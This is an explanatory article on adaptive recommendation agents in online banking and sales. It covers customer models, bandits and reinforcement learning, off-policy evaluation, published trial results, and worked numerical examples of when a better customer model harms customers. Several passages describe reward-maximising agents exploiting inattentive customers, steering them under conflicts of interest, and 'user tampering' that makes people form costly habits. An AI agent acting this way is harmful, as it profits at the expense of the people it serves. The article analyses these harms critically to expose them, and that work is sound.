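# Agents that learn a model of the customer in online banking and sales, and how they can harm the people they model

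## What a customer model is and how an agent chooses an offer with it

A customer model is the set of inferences a bank's or seller's software has made about one person's needs, habits, attitude to risk and likely responses to an offer. An adaptive agent is software that uses such a model to choose the next offer, or how to present it, and changes its choices as it learns from the customer's responses. The offer may be a credit card on a bank's home page, a savings account in an e-mail or a reminder to finish a tax return. Researchers were designing customer models for online banks by 2000, and firms now apply related methods to advertisements, news pages and phone notifications. A good model can help someone find a suitable product, but it can equally identify customers who overpay, borrow more than they can repay or never read the terms.

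Research papers usually call a customer model a "user model". *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) defines this as a structured representation of a person's preferences, needs, behaviours and demographic details, and traces the term to the late 1970s. One of the first working examples was Grundy, a program that Elaine Rich described in 1979. Acting as a librarian, it matched a reader to stereotypes (predefined bundles of traits), suggested novels, and adjusted the stereotypes over time as readers responded. Grundy had most of the parts of a modern sales agent, but a librarian, unlike a seller, earns nothing from which novel the reader chooses.

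### Asking the customer and watching the customer

Software can build a customer model from answers to a questionnaire or form, which gives an explicit model, or from the customer's behaviour, which gives an implicit one. *Preference Based Customer Models for Electronic Banking* (Fridgen, Schackmann and Volkert, 2000), an early design from the University of Augsburg, describes a weakness of each. Questions work only if the customer has a consistent view of the answers, and most bank customers are not experts. The bank also has to stop asking when customers lose patience or become unwilling to reveal more. Data on behaviour is plentiful but imprecise. A customer who looks up a high-risk stock may want to buy it or may just be curious, so a bank that responds by showing mainly risky products is inferring too much from a single search.

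Customer profiling has moved towards observing people instead of asking them for information. Purificato and colleagues report that recent studies collect data almost solely by implicit or hybrid means, because people found forms tedious or did not want to disclose information, which made explicit profiles less accurate. They also describe "pseudo-explicit" profiling, in which a system collects facts that a person published for another purpose, such as opening a social-network account. These methods give the firm more data and the customer fewer chances to notice or correct what the model contains.

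Some banking designs combine the two. *Multi-Channel Personalization for Internet Banking* (Cesario, Folino and colleagues, 2004) describes ITB@NK, a web front end for existing bank systems. A new visitor answers a short questionnaire about topics of interest. The software then groups visitors by how they browse and estimates, for each group, the probability of moving from any page to any other. It uses the results to recommend pages, fill in forms with the values the customer would probably have typed, and restyle links. In the sample page, a link of high interest to the visitor appears in large red type and an ordinary link in small blue type. The designers objected to the older method of applying fixed rules to a profile created at registration, because the rules take considerable effort to write and update, the profiles go out of date, and having to supply preferences makes a site less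 attractive to its users. They expected some visitors to answer even the short questionnaire badly, so they also used the preferences of similar visitors.

### From information to preferences, and from preferences to action

Fridgen and colleagues wanted a single store of knowledge about each customer that every part of the bank could use. They split the reasoning around it into two inferences.

The system first fills the model with plain information, such as age, earnings, past dealings with the bank and financial know-how, from conversations with the customer or the human adviser and from the bank's databases. Where facts are missing, it fills them in from stereotypes, much as Grundy did. An inference called I1 then works out the customer's preferences from that information. This is treated as a problem of diagnosis because the customer has not stated the preferences outright. A second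 inference, I2, uses the preferences to choose an action by searching for the product or bundle of products that matches them best. If the customer or the adviser enters something new, it overrides the stereotype, I1 runs again, and usually a new consultation follows.

In this design, "preference" covers any statement of how close or distant the customer feels to a problem (investing, covering a risk) or a product (a particular stock). It also covers basic attitudes, such as appetite for risk and whether the customer leans towards convenient solutions or financially optimised ones. An adviser could use a recorded preference for convenience to spare a busy customer some paperwork, but a seller could use it to find customers who will not shop around.

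The architecture doesn't prevent the second use. Fridgen and colleagues considered it an advantage that different I2 components can use the same customer model, and their examples range from advice on financing and inheritance tax to "directing one-to-one-promotions". So the advice and the advertising may use the same knowledge of the customer and differ in the purpose that somebody has written into the second step.

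They also distinguished a customer's stated goals from the customer's needs, which may differ because people make mistakes in setting goals. In their example, a customer plans to buy real estate partly on credit. That goal calls for information about property and loans, but the customer may also need to look at other investments and other ways to pay. An agent that models only goals will efficiently help this customer carry out a bad plan.

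It is harder to say whether it should do anything else. In a footnote they write that no general statement is possible on whether an adviser should "mainly follow the will of his customer or should try to educate". An adviser who follows the customer's will respects their judgement, but will sometimes carry out a mistake. Educating the customer may prevent the mistake, but the adviser then has to replace the customer's view of their own interest with someone else's. If that other person earns money from the result, the customer may have no way to tell education from a sales pitch. Much of the later research on advice and steering centres on this question, which better inference does not settle.

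Fridgen and colleagues also faced a more practical objection from other researchers, who thought human decisions were too complex for any useful model. They replied that they aimed to deduce needs rather than model behaviour, and only in investment, finance and insurance. Limiting the domain is reasonable, but the appeal to needs is weak, because a bank can check a prediction of behaviour against what the customer does next but cannot confirm from its logs that a need was real. When they wrote the paper, they were introducing customer models at a major German bank, but it contains no results from that work.

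### The loop in a present-day agent

In the 2000 design, experts were to help write the knowledge that both inferences relied on. An agent today learns most of it from customers' responses. It repeatedly observes the customer, updates its model, chooses an offer, records what the customer does, and adjusts its rule for choosing.

*Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) describes such a loop at full scale in an app that guides people through their income-tax return. For each user, an agent decided when to send a message, by which channel (e-mail, push notification or inside the app) and in which wording. It used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible values for the effect of each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. The agent therefore tries options with uncertain effects now and then, and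 picks poor ones less often as evidence builds up.

The trial randomly assigned 6.4 million users to either the agents or the app's existing hand-written campaign rules for two months of a 2025 filing season. The agents' messages led to 21% fewer unsubscriptions, and their users filed earlier, though the other group had caught up by the deadline. The trial's size and random assignment make the average effects fairly credible, but the explanation for them is less certain. Jeunen and Wheeler, who work for Aampe, the company that sells the system, attribute the results to the agents learning when not to send messages, and mention "fewer total interventions". But in their results section, they report that message frequency was stable and rule out lower volume as the cause.

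*Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of the same infrastructure on a ride-hailing and food-delivery app. Both groups received the ordinary messages, and the treated group also received push notifications from the agents. This test had a different ambiguity, because a stronger response in the treated group could come from better-chosen messages or simply from more messages.

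### State, action, reward and policy

Four terms describe any agent of this kind, and a bank's website can serve as an example for defining them. *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh) uses records from two banks whose websites showed each visitor one of a fixed set of offers. The first bank had seven offers and the second had twelve.

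- The state, $s_t$, is everything the agent has on the visitor at visit $t$. Here it was a list of numbers: how often the visitor had seen each offer, the time since the last visit, past clicks, location, hour of the day, demographic variables, and interest scores based on which parts of the site the visitor had read.
- The action, $a_t$, is the offer that the agent shows.
- The reward, $r_t$, is the number that the agent's designers have built it to maximise. Here it was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.
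- The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing. It gives the probability of showing offer $a$ to a visitor in state $s$.

In this system, the state serves as the customer model. The interest scores are the closest equivalent to the preferences in the Augsburg design, but they measure attention, and a person may read a lot about a loan they should not take.

### One visit or many: bandits and reinforcement learning

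A contextual bandit is the simpler of two common ways to learn a policy. It looks at the visitor's features, estimates the immediate reward of each offer, and favours the offer with the highest estimate. The name dates from the 1950s and refers to the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and has to find out which one pays. "Contextual" means that the best machine may differ from one gambler to the next. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, traces the problem to William Thompson, who in 1933 was troubled by medical trials that kept assigning treatments blindly while evidence accumulated about which one worked. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) brought the method to web pages by treating the choice of a news article for each reader as a contextual bandit problem.

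Reinforcement learning, in the sense that matters here, counts the whole series of visits. Theocharous and colleagues put the contrast in terms of visits and visitors. A bandit treats every visit as if a new person had arrived. Reinforcement learning follows one person from the first visit to the last and tries to maximise the expected sum

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t ,$$

where $T$ is the largest number of visits and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later click counts against one today. In practice the agent scores each offer by its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the best total it can expect from the state in which the offer leaves the customer.

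A bandit and reinforcement learning can choose different offers for the same bank page. Suppose 10% of visitors click on a credit card discount, but only 10% of those who see it return. For a guide to household budgeting, 4% click and 60% return. The chance of a click on the second visit is 20%, whichever offer came first. The bandit compares 0.10 with 0.04 and shows the card. Reinforcement learning with $\gamma = 1$ also counts expected clicks on the second visit, which gives $0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.12$ clicks for the card and $0.04 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.16$ for the guide, so it shows the guide. If $\gamma$ is below 0.6, it shows the card instead.

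A bandit's features can include every earlier visit, but it doesn't account for how today's offer will affect the customer later. Reinforcement learning does, which is why it attracts firms that care about lifetime value (the total a customer yields over all visits). Theocharous and colleagues give the example of an offer that loses money at first but "brings her back to spend more money in the future". The budgeting guide might bring a customer back because it helped. A stream of teasers that gets people into the habit of checking the site would score just as well, since the score counts clicks regardless of why people made them.

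### Learning by trying things on people

An agent that always showed the offer with the best record so far could settle on a mediocre one and never find out. So it explores: it sometimes shows an offer whose effect is uncertain, in order to learn. Theocharous and colleagues used a common rule for this, which shows the offer with the highest estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and shares the remaining $\varepsilon$ equally among the others. With seven offers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each of the six others would appear to about one visitor in sixty. (Textbooks call the alternative to exploring "exploitation", meaning the use of what the agent has already learned. That is unrelated to exploiting a customer, which means profiting from a person's error or weakness at that person's cost.)

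The two banks assigned each visitor, at the first visit, to either a targeted or a random strategy for the rest of the campaign, rather than just making an occasional random offer. Random offers accounted for about 20,000 of some 200,000 interactions at the first bank and 250,000 of 4 million at the second.

An analyst can also use those records to estimate how a new policy would do. A log shows how a customer responded to the offer they saw, but not how they would have responded to other offers. This is why Vowpal Wabbit's *Contextual bandit content personalization*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, lists four things in each data point: the context, the action, the reward, and the probability with which the agent chose the action. The analyst can use that probability to reweight the old records. If the old policy showed an offer one time in ten and the new one would show it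 half the time, each record of that offer counts five times.

Whether exploration wrongs anyone depends on what the agent is trying out. A random banner does a visitor very little harm, but a random credit limit, interest rate or repayment date could do a lot. The benefits of what the agent learns go to the firm and to later customers, and seldom to the person harmed. Thompson's worry also applies to a bank that never adapts, because it keeps giving everybody the same product long after its records could have shown that the product suits some of them badly.

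### Reward, choice and welfare

Suppose an agent shows a customer a credit card. She clicks, applies, and over the next year pays interest on a balance that her savings could have cleared. The firm's reward is 1 if the designers chose to count clicks, or the interest if they chose to count revenue. The customer's choice was to take the card. Her welfare is how much better or worse off the card leaves her than she would otherwise have been, and she is probably worse off unless she had a good reason to keep her savings untouched. These three quantities are different, and the agent observes only the reward and the choice.

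People who build such systems often assume that a customer who accepted an offer must have wanted it. Acceptance is fair evidence of this when the customer understands the product and can easily go elsewhere, but it is poor evidence for the customers Fridgen and colleagues had in mind, non-experts who may have set the wrong goal. It is even poorer evidence where the firm earns more when the customer makes a mistake.

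The tax-filing trial shows how easily an evaluation can fail to measure customers' welfare. Jeunen and Wheeler describe the app's mission as helping people who would otherwise skip filing or overpay. They measured two outcomes, unsubscriptions and the date of filing. Earlier filing may well be good for people, and fewer unsubscriptions suggest less annoyance, but neither outcome measures whether anyone paid less tax than they would have under the old campaign.

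Maximizing the reward can even work against the firm's own goal. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a test of about five versions of a push notification on a large consumer marketplace. One candidate reward would have led the bandit to work against the company's main goal. The company caught the problem before launch with an offline check, which it could run because it had defined that goal and collected data on it. Few firms have comparable data on how their offers affect people's welfare.

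A customer can come to harm in this loop in several ways:

- The customer model may be wrong, so that one look at a risky stock becomes a taste for risk and the agent offers products that do not fit.
- Exploration may do harm, because the agent finds out that an offer is bad for people by making it to some of them.
- The firm may exploit a customer, using an accurate model to profit from that person's error or weakness at that person's cost.
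- An agent that counts later visits may engage in user tampering, which means changing a customer's preferences or habits so that later offers earn more.
- Under a conflict of interest the agent may steer the customer towards the option that pays the seller or adviser and away from the one that suits the customer.
- The profile itself may leak, or the firm may put it to a use that the customer never expected, and this can hurt someone whose every offer was a good one.

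## What banks' own records show about the gain from adapting

A firm has a reason to accept the risks of an adaptive agent only if the agent earns more than a simpler method would. The adaptive gain is how much more the firm earns by fitting offers to each customer than by showing everyone the single best offer. A bank that has shown some offers at random could estimate this gain from its own logs. Published studies mostly compare the agent with other baselines, such as random offers or the firm's previous method, and almost always measure the gain in clicks, sales or revenue.

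### Two banks and two algorithms

Theocharous and colleagues published their study of two bank websites in 2015. The method is now dated, but the records came from real bank visitors, while most of the later studies below use records from other industries. Besides browsing, the customer model included age, income and home value, and details of each visit such as the operating system, the day of the week, and whether it was a busy or free time on a weekday.

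Their greedy algorithm considers one visit at a time. For each offer, it trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from a visitor's features whether they will click. It uses only the 20% of features that carry the most information about clicks. The policy then shows the offer with the highest predicted chance of a click, except on the 10% of visits that it uses to explore.

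The long-run algorithm, called fitted Q iteration, starts from the greedy forests and looks at pairs of consecutive visits by the same person. For each pair it computes a new target for the forests to predict,

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_a(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is 1 if the person clicked at visit $t$, $Q_a(s_{t+1})$ is the current forecast for offer $a$ at the next visit, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If someone did not click today but the best offer next time has a forecast of 0.06, today's offer gets a score of 0.054 instead of zero. The algorithm retrains the forests on these targets and repeats the process, and each pass carries information about clicks one visit further back. The passes do not improve steadily, so the researchers tested the policy from each pass on separate visitors and kept the best.

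The paper reports its results as charts and gives no percentage gain. On both banks' records, the greedy policy did best on clicks per visit and the long-run policy did best on clicks per visitor, as the researchers had expected. The charts for the first bank span roughly 0.04 to 0.06 clicks, so the differences are probably no more than a click or two per hundred. The only other policy compared was random display. Always showing the bank's most popular offer would presumably also beat random display, so the charts don't show how much of the gain came from knowing the customer.

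### Clicks per visit and clicks per visitor

The two measures differ by a single factor:

$$\frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{visitors}} = \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{visits}} \times \frac{\text{visits}}{\text{visitors}} .$$

Theocharous and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary policies. Under policy 1, nobody returns and half of the visitors click, so there are 0.5 clicks both per visit and per visitor. Under policy 2, four visitors make 17 visits and click six times, which is about 0.35 clicks per visit (6/17) but 1.5 per visitor (6/4). Policy 2 gets three times as many clicks from each visitor because visits per visitor rise from 1 to 4.25.

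The paper concludes that policy 2 brings in more revenue, but the figure counts only clicks and doesn't show whether the visitors were better off. Four people made 11 visits without clicking on anything. They may have been comparing products carefully, or they may have developed a habit of checking the site.

The other illustration is a carmaker's website. A greedy strategy shows the visitor a discount immediately. The long-run strategy first shows a finance offer and a deal on servicing, and shows the discount later. This may well be better for the carmaker, but a buyer who would have taken the discount on the first visit has to wait for it, and may have signed a finance agreement in the meantime.

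Only about 5% of visits to the real banks were return visits, which left little repeat business to learn from. At that rate, the first bank's training records would hold roughly 9,000 return visits out of 180,000. A hundred visits came from about 95 people, so the two measures could differ by only about 5% under the policies then in use.

### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

Neither bank had deployed the new policies. Theocharous and colleagues estimated their performance from the visitors who had seen random offers, a procedure called off-policy evaluation. It reweights each old record by the ratio of the new policy's probability of showing that offer to the old policy's, and for a series of visits the ratios multiply. If $\pi_b$ is the old policy and $\pi_e$ the new one, visitor $i$ contributes

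$$\hat\rho_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t \prod_{j=1}^{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_b(a_j \mid s_j)} ,$$

and the average over all visitors estimates the clicks per visitor that the new policy would earn. The estimate is right on average, provided that the old policy gave some chance to every offer the new one might show.

Suppose a bank has shown seven offers at random, each with probability 1/7. The new policy shows its favourite with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 1/60. A record of the favourite then counts 6.3 times and a record of any other offer about 0.12 times. If 10% of people click on the favourite and 4% on the others, the reweighted average for one visit is

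$$\tfrac{1}{7} \times 6.3 \times 0.10 + \tfrac{6}{7} \times \tfrac{7}{60} \times 0.04 = 0.094 ,$$

which is exactly what the new policy would earn, $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.04$.

Returning visitors make the estimate much less stable. Someone who happened to see the favourite on two visits and clicked on the second counts as $0.9 \times 6.3^2$, or about 36 clicks. After five such visits the weight is about 9,900, and random display would produce that sequence for only one in 16,807 five-time visitors. The estimate can therefore depend on a handful of people. Lifetime value matters most for customers with long histories, but their records provide the least information about a new policy.

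Making the new policy more random would bring it closer to the old one, which would make the estimate more reliable. But the bank would then be evaluating a worse policy than the one it wanted to run.

Because an average can mislead, Theocharous and colleagues also computed a lower bound, a value that the policy's true performance exceeds with a chosen confidence $1-\delta$. The simplest version uses Student's $t$ distribution:

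$$\rho_- = \bar X - \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\, t_{1-\delta,\,n-1} ,$$

where $\bar X$ is the average of the $n$ weighted records, $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a multiplier of about 1.64 for 95% confidence in a large sample. Take 10,000 visitors with an average of 0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The lower bound is about 0.040, so the bank can't be confident that the policy beats a baseline of 0.045. With 40,000 visitors and the same average, the bound rises to just over 0.045 and the policy passes.

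This version assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is doubtful when a few weights are very large. A second method, the bootstrap, estimates how much the average varies by resampling the old records. It assumes that future customers will resemble past ones. A third method, based on a concentration inequality, makes no such assumption but gives a much lower bound.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) compared the three methods on artificial data with a few very large values, allowing each a 5% error rate. The third method never overstated the true average in 100,000 trials, so its estimates were lower than they needed to be. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size, while the $t$ method's was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones.

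### What a "safe" policy guarantees

In this research, "safe" has a narrow meaning. The firm chooses a performance baseline and an acceptable error rate, and Theocharous and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it proposes a policy that performs below the baseline no more often than that error rate. They add that calling a policy safe expresses a belief based on the data, not a property of the policy itself.

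They also avoid a common mistake by using a fifth of the records to choose one candidate policy and testing it once on the rest. If a bank tests two policies on the same records and accepts a 5% risk of error for each, its risk of passing at least one bad policy can reach 10%, and that risk rises with every further policy.

Performance here means the number of clicks or acceptances, so the banks consider a policy safe if its clicks will probably not fall below the chosen baseline. An agent that got its clicks by showing expensive loans to people short of money could pass this test. The 2020 paper mentions long-term objectives "both for the user and the business", but the reward is 1 whenever the user accepts a recommendation, and nothing in the calculation measures customer welfare.

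A bank could replace the click in the formula with "no missed payment in the next year", and the same method would then bound how much harm a new policy might do, which is close to the aim of risk-constrained learning. The bank would need to wait a year for the outcome and have old records in which it had varied the offers.

### Keeping customers and pricing their credit

Some researchers have proposed reinforcement learning as a way to stop customers from leaving a bank. In *From Persistent Homology to Reinforcement Learning with Applications for Retail Banking*, a thesis written in collaboration with a Luxembourg savings bank, Charlier (2019) explains that banks worried about losing customers because new European payment rules had opened them to more competition and younger customers seemed ready to switch. *MQLV* (Charlier, Ormazabal and colleagues, 2019) presents a method from that project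 as part of a strategy to reduce churn, the rate at which customers leave.

The paper models a customer's spending as fluctuating at random and drifting back towards a long-run average. It then uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to estimate the probability that spending will end above a threshold, which could stand for an event such as a default. A bank could use the result to set credit card limits or judge loan applications. The paper does not measure churn.

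To protect confidentiality, Charlier and colleagues tested their method on up to 50,000 artificial spending histories at a time, after checking that such histories resembled a small sample of transactions from one client. With the threshold set at the long-run average, the right answer was 50%. The method gave 49.9% to 50.2% in the main tests, and a standard option-pricing formula gave 47.9%.

They take this accuracy as a sign that the method has learned the "optimal policy of money management". A correct probability in an artificial process shows that the calculation works, but not that a real customer should spend differently or that anyone would stay with a bank that used the method.

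A firmer claim of profit comes from pricing. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, a 2022 paper, reports that the American bank Bank One adopted an earlier model developed by Trench and colleagues, who estimated that it raised annual profit by about 5%, or $75 million. A profit figure doesn't show whether the gain came from lower interest rates that won new borrowers or from higher rates that existing borrowers failed to notice.

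### Choosing the next best action

"Next best action" is a trade term for software that decides which discount, promotion or message a customer should get next. *Next Best Action* (Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Lyft, the American ride-hailing company. The paper is about ride coupons and has no bank data, but a bank could use the same method with its own products.

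They sorted riders into eight groups by how recently, how often and how lucratively they had ridden in the past 28 days. Each week the agent could send a coupon or do nothing. From 52 weeks of records, they estimated what each group was worth with and without a coupon, and how likely its members were to move to another group. They reweighted the records because Lyft had not sent past coupons at random. The method then chooses $\zeta(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ with a rider in group $s$, so as to maximise

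$$\sum_{s,a} \zeta(s,a)\,\hat R(s,a) ,$$

where $\hat R(s,a)$ is the estimated immediate reward. The choice has to respect the estimated movements between groups and a cap on coupons. The solution also yields a "shadow price" for each limit, which is the extra long-run value the firm would gain by relaxing that limit slightly.

The resulting policy sent fewer coupons to the best customers and more to lapsed high-value riders and to newcomers, who might form a habit of riding. Estimated lifetime value was 19% higher than under Lyft's historical policy and 8% higher than under a policy that maximised immediate reward. These figures imply that maximising immediate reward was already about 10% better than the historical policy, so roughly half the gain came from better targeting and half from accounting for later rewards.

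"Lifetime" overstates the period covered here. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten weeks away counts for about a third as much as one today, and a reward a year away counts for less than half of one percent as much.

Ramachandiran and colleagues obtained these gains offline, using a model of riders estimated from a later 16 weeks of records. Testing on later data guards against a policy that suits only one period, but a hidden reason for past coupons, such as a local event that also affected rides, could bias the data in both periods. They acknowledge this limit and suggest a live test as the next step.

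The paper's abstract mentions user welfare as something a constraint could protect, but none of the paper's six kinds of constraint measures it. The closest are a cap on how often people see an offer, to prevent fatigue, and a fairness rule that guarantees each group a minimum number of offers. Such a guarantee is probably welcome when the offers are ride discounts, but might not be when they are loan promotions.

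### Retail offers since 2025

Other recent work on offers comes from retail rather than banking. Tanković and Šajina (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits*, replayed a retailer's coupon records through a prototype that predicts which coupons a shopper will save for use. They had not yet compared it with other methods or tested it live, so the paper gives no figure for the gain from adapting.

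It uses a language model to turn each shopper's learned weights into a written portrait. The sample portrait describes a brand-loyal shopper who buys when supplies run low and for whom "deep discounts are not essential". A seller could use this to stop sending irrelevant coupons, or to give a loyal customer a smaller discount than everyone else.

A log can contain less information than its size suggests. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) uses records of about 200,000 e-mails asking customers to extend a service contract, with 113 features for each offer. Only 0.3% of customers, about 600 people, did so within three days. The paper compares algorithms in a simulation built from these records, so its results don't directly measure what customers did.

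Advertising records suggest why firms still expect to gain from targeting. Singh (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests*, analysed nearly 14 million records from a dataset in which advertising was assigned almost at random. The fifth of customers whom advertising was predicted to influence most accounted for 77.7% of the extra conversions. The evidence about individuals was weaker, and one method could confidently identify only 1.9% of customers as persuadable. The dataset's 12 customer features are anonymous, so nobody can tell from it whether the persuadable customers needed the product or found it hard to say no.

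Live tests avoid much of the guesswork. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports a trial of almost two weeks on a retailer's product pages, in which a bandit rearranged rows of products while everyone in the control group saw the same fixed order. On the web, the click rate rose by 4.9% and order conversion by 2.8%. This is close to the comparison needed to measure the gain from adapting, although nobody had shown that the control group saw the best fixed order.

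The improvement was larger on the web, where most visitors had not logged in, than in the app, where the seller knew much more about them. This suggests that part of the gain came from finding a better arrangement in general, with little help from a detailed customer model. (The app may also have had less room to improve.)

The paper calls offline comparison of bandits "inherently infeasible", because a log holds responses only to what the old policy showed. This is fair for an agent that always picks its top-scoring option, because its log has no records of the alternatives, but it is too strong as a general rule. If the old policy randomised its choices and recorded their probabilities, the logged responses can be reweighted to evaluate a new policy. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) also describes a live test on a fantasy-sports service with over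 six million users, and reports a significant improvement in a combined reward. Neither paper's reported gains include a measure of whether customers were better off.

### Figures that banks have published

The banks' own figures are larger and harder to interpret. The Singaporean bank DBS put the economic value of its data analytics and AI at about SGD 1 billion in 2025, from more than 430 uses. Forrester's *DBS Bank’s Billion-Dollar AI Dream — Realized* gives SGD 370 million for 2023. These totals cover all the bank's uses of AI, so they don't show how much it earned by adapting offers. The bank's chief executive credited "contextual nudges" with helping to attract new customers, according to Fintech News Singapore, and expected AI's value to become harder to isolate as it spread through daily work.

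The Star's *DBS retail wealth push pays off handsomely* (2026) reports that customer-initiated contact with wealth planning managers tripled in the first four months of 2026. DBS had been sending these customers portfolio updates and market news. The report gives no comparison group, however, and market conditions or publicity could also have prompted customers to call. Talking to a planner more often may help customers save sensibly, or it may lead them to buy more products.

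The Australian bank CommBank comes closest to reporting a customer outcome. It has used a machine-learning "Customer Engagement Engine" since 2015, and one tool built on it looks for government payments that a customer could claim. Mi3, a marketing publication, reported that, according to a bank executive, the tool had unlocked more than a billion dollars, an average of $710 for each customer who used it. At that average, a billion dollars would correspond to about 1.4 million customers.

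Money in a customer's account is far better evidence of welfare than a click. But the figure comes from the bank itself, and some of those people would have claimed the money anyway, so the tool's true benefit is smaller by an unknown amount. The tool's task was also easy, because the government paid and the bank had no reason to prefer that customers go without the money.

CommBank (2026) reports another customer outcome, a fall of over 20% in customers' fraud losses between the first halves of its 2025 and 2026 financial years, and says its AI-based payment checks and warnings played a crucial role. If the checks caused the fall, they benefited customers, but the bank and its customers already share an interest in stopping thieves.

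### What a log leaves out

A log can support an estimate only for offers that the firm has made to similar people. If a bank has never offered a low-cost loan to customers with thin credit histories, reweighting its records can't show how they would have managed one. Where staff chose the offers, the log may also lack their reasons. If an adviser steered a customer away from a risky fund because she was worried, and the database doesn't record her worry, an algorithm trained on it may wrongly predict that the fund puts off people of her age and income.

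The first bank's records also covered only one month, which is long enough to count clicks on a credit card offer but too short to see who was still paying interest a year later.

Banks have less excuse than most sellers for ignoring outcomes. An online shop rarely learns whether a purchase was a mistake, but a bank has records of fees, overdrafts, interest and missed payments. The published 2015 study compares only clicks, but if the two banks in it chose at random which visitors got random offers, they could also have compared missed payments in the random and targeted groups a year later.

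Such a comparison would miss whatever happened outside the bank. A customer may repay one bank's loan on time by borrowing from another lender, and the first bank will record a success. The log also doesn't include what people believed when they accepted, so a borrower who understood the interest rate and one who misread it leave the same entry. A customer who stops visiting looks the same in the records whether she found a better bank or gave up on getting help from this one.

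## Formal models of when knowing a customer better hurts the customer

A formal model specifies everyone's gains and losses at the start, including those that a bank's log leaves out, so it can show exactly when a better customer model helps the customer and when it hurts her. Experiments and market data are needed to measure how often each case occurs.

### Two offers and an inattentive customer

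In an invented example, a bank can show each customer one of two offers, either a plain savings account or a credit card with a low introductory rate and a high late fee. Attentive customers pay on time and get some use from the card. Inattentive customers miss payments, which costs them far more than the bank earns, because it also damages their credit records and makes later loans more expensive.

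| Offer and customer | Bank earns | Customer gains |
|---|---|---|
| A, any customer | £2 | £10 |
| B, attentive customer | £1 | £4 |
| B, inattentive customer | £5 | −£30 |

One customer in five is inattentive. The bank cares only about income, and customers accept whatever it shows them.

Without a customer model, the bank has to show everyone the same offer. Offer B would earn it $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 5 = £1.80$ per customer, which is less than the £2 it earns from offer A, so it shows A and each customer gains £10.

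If the bank has a perfect model of who is inattentive, it shows B to those customers and A to the rest. Its income rises to $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 5 = £2.60$ per customer, while average customer welfare falls to $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-30) = £2$. Attentive customers are unaffected. Each inattentive customer is £40 worse off than before, and the bank earns only £3 more from each.

The bank's switching point follows from the table. If the bank thinks a customer is inattentive with probability $p$, it expects to earn $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$ from B, which exceeds £2 when $p$ is above 0.25. The customer expects to gain $4 - 34p$ from B, which is less than £10 at every value of $p$, so no customer is better off with the switch. Before the bank had a model, it assigned every customer a $p$ of 0.2, just below that threshold.

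A much less accurate model does nearly as much damage. Suppose the bank has a signal that is right 80% of the time for both kinds of customer. Out of 100 customers it flags 32, of whom 16 are inattentive and 16 are attentive. A flagged customer has a $p$ of 0.5 and sees B. An unflagged one has a $p$ of about 0.06 and sees A. The bank earns

$$0.16 \times 5 + 0.16 \times 1 + 0.68 \times 2 = £2.32$$

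per customer, and customers gain

$$0.16 \times (-30) + 0.16 \times 4 + 0.68 \times 10 = £2.64 .$$

The average customer does slightly better than under the perfect model because the signal misses four inattentive customers in every hundred. But 16 attentive customers now see B as well, and each gains £6 less than before.

If the signal is right less than about 57% of the time, even flagged customers stay below the 0.25 threshold and the bank ignores the signal. Just above that accuracy, the bank earns almost nothing extra by using the signal, but average customer welfare drops from £10 to about £3.40. A firm's small gain from adapting to its customers can therefore come with a large loss for them.

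Better knowledge can also help customers. Suppose 30% of customers are inattentive instead of 20%. Without a model, the bank now shows B to everyone, because that earns £2.20 per customer, and customers lose £6.20 on average. A perfect model lets the bank show A to the attentive customers, which raises its income to £2.90 per customer and cuts the average loss to £2. The effect of a customer model therefore depends on what the bank would do without one. Not having a model protects inattentive customers only while there are too few of them to make showing everyone B more profitable than showing everyone A.

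### The same offers over several visits

So far B has only exploited existing inattention. Suppose it can also cause inattention. Each time an attentive customer gets B, she has a 0.3 probability of becoming permanently inattentive, perhaps because she has got used to carrying a balance.

Take a customer whom the bank knows to be attentive. Over two visits, showing A both times earns £4. Showing B first and then whichever offer pays better earns

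$$1 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 2 = £3.90 ,$$

so the bank sticks with A. Over three visits, showing A each time earns £6, while starting with B earns

$$1 + 0.3 \times (5 + 5) + 0.7 \times (2 + 2) = £6.80 .$$

Offer B costs the bank £1 today and adds an expected £0.90 at every later visit, so it takes two later visits to recover the cost. The customer would have gained £30 from seeing A three times, but if the bank starts with B, her expected gain is $4 + 0.3 \times (-60) + 0.7 \times 20 = 0$.

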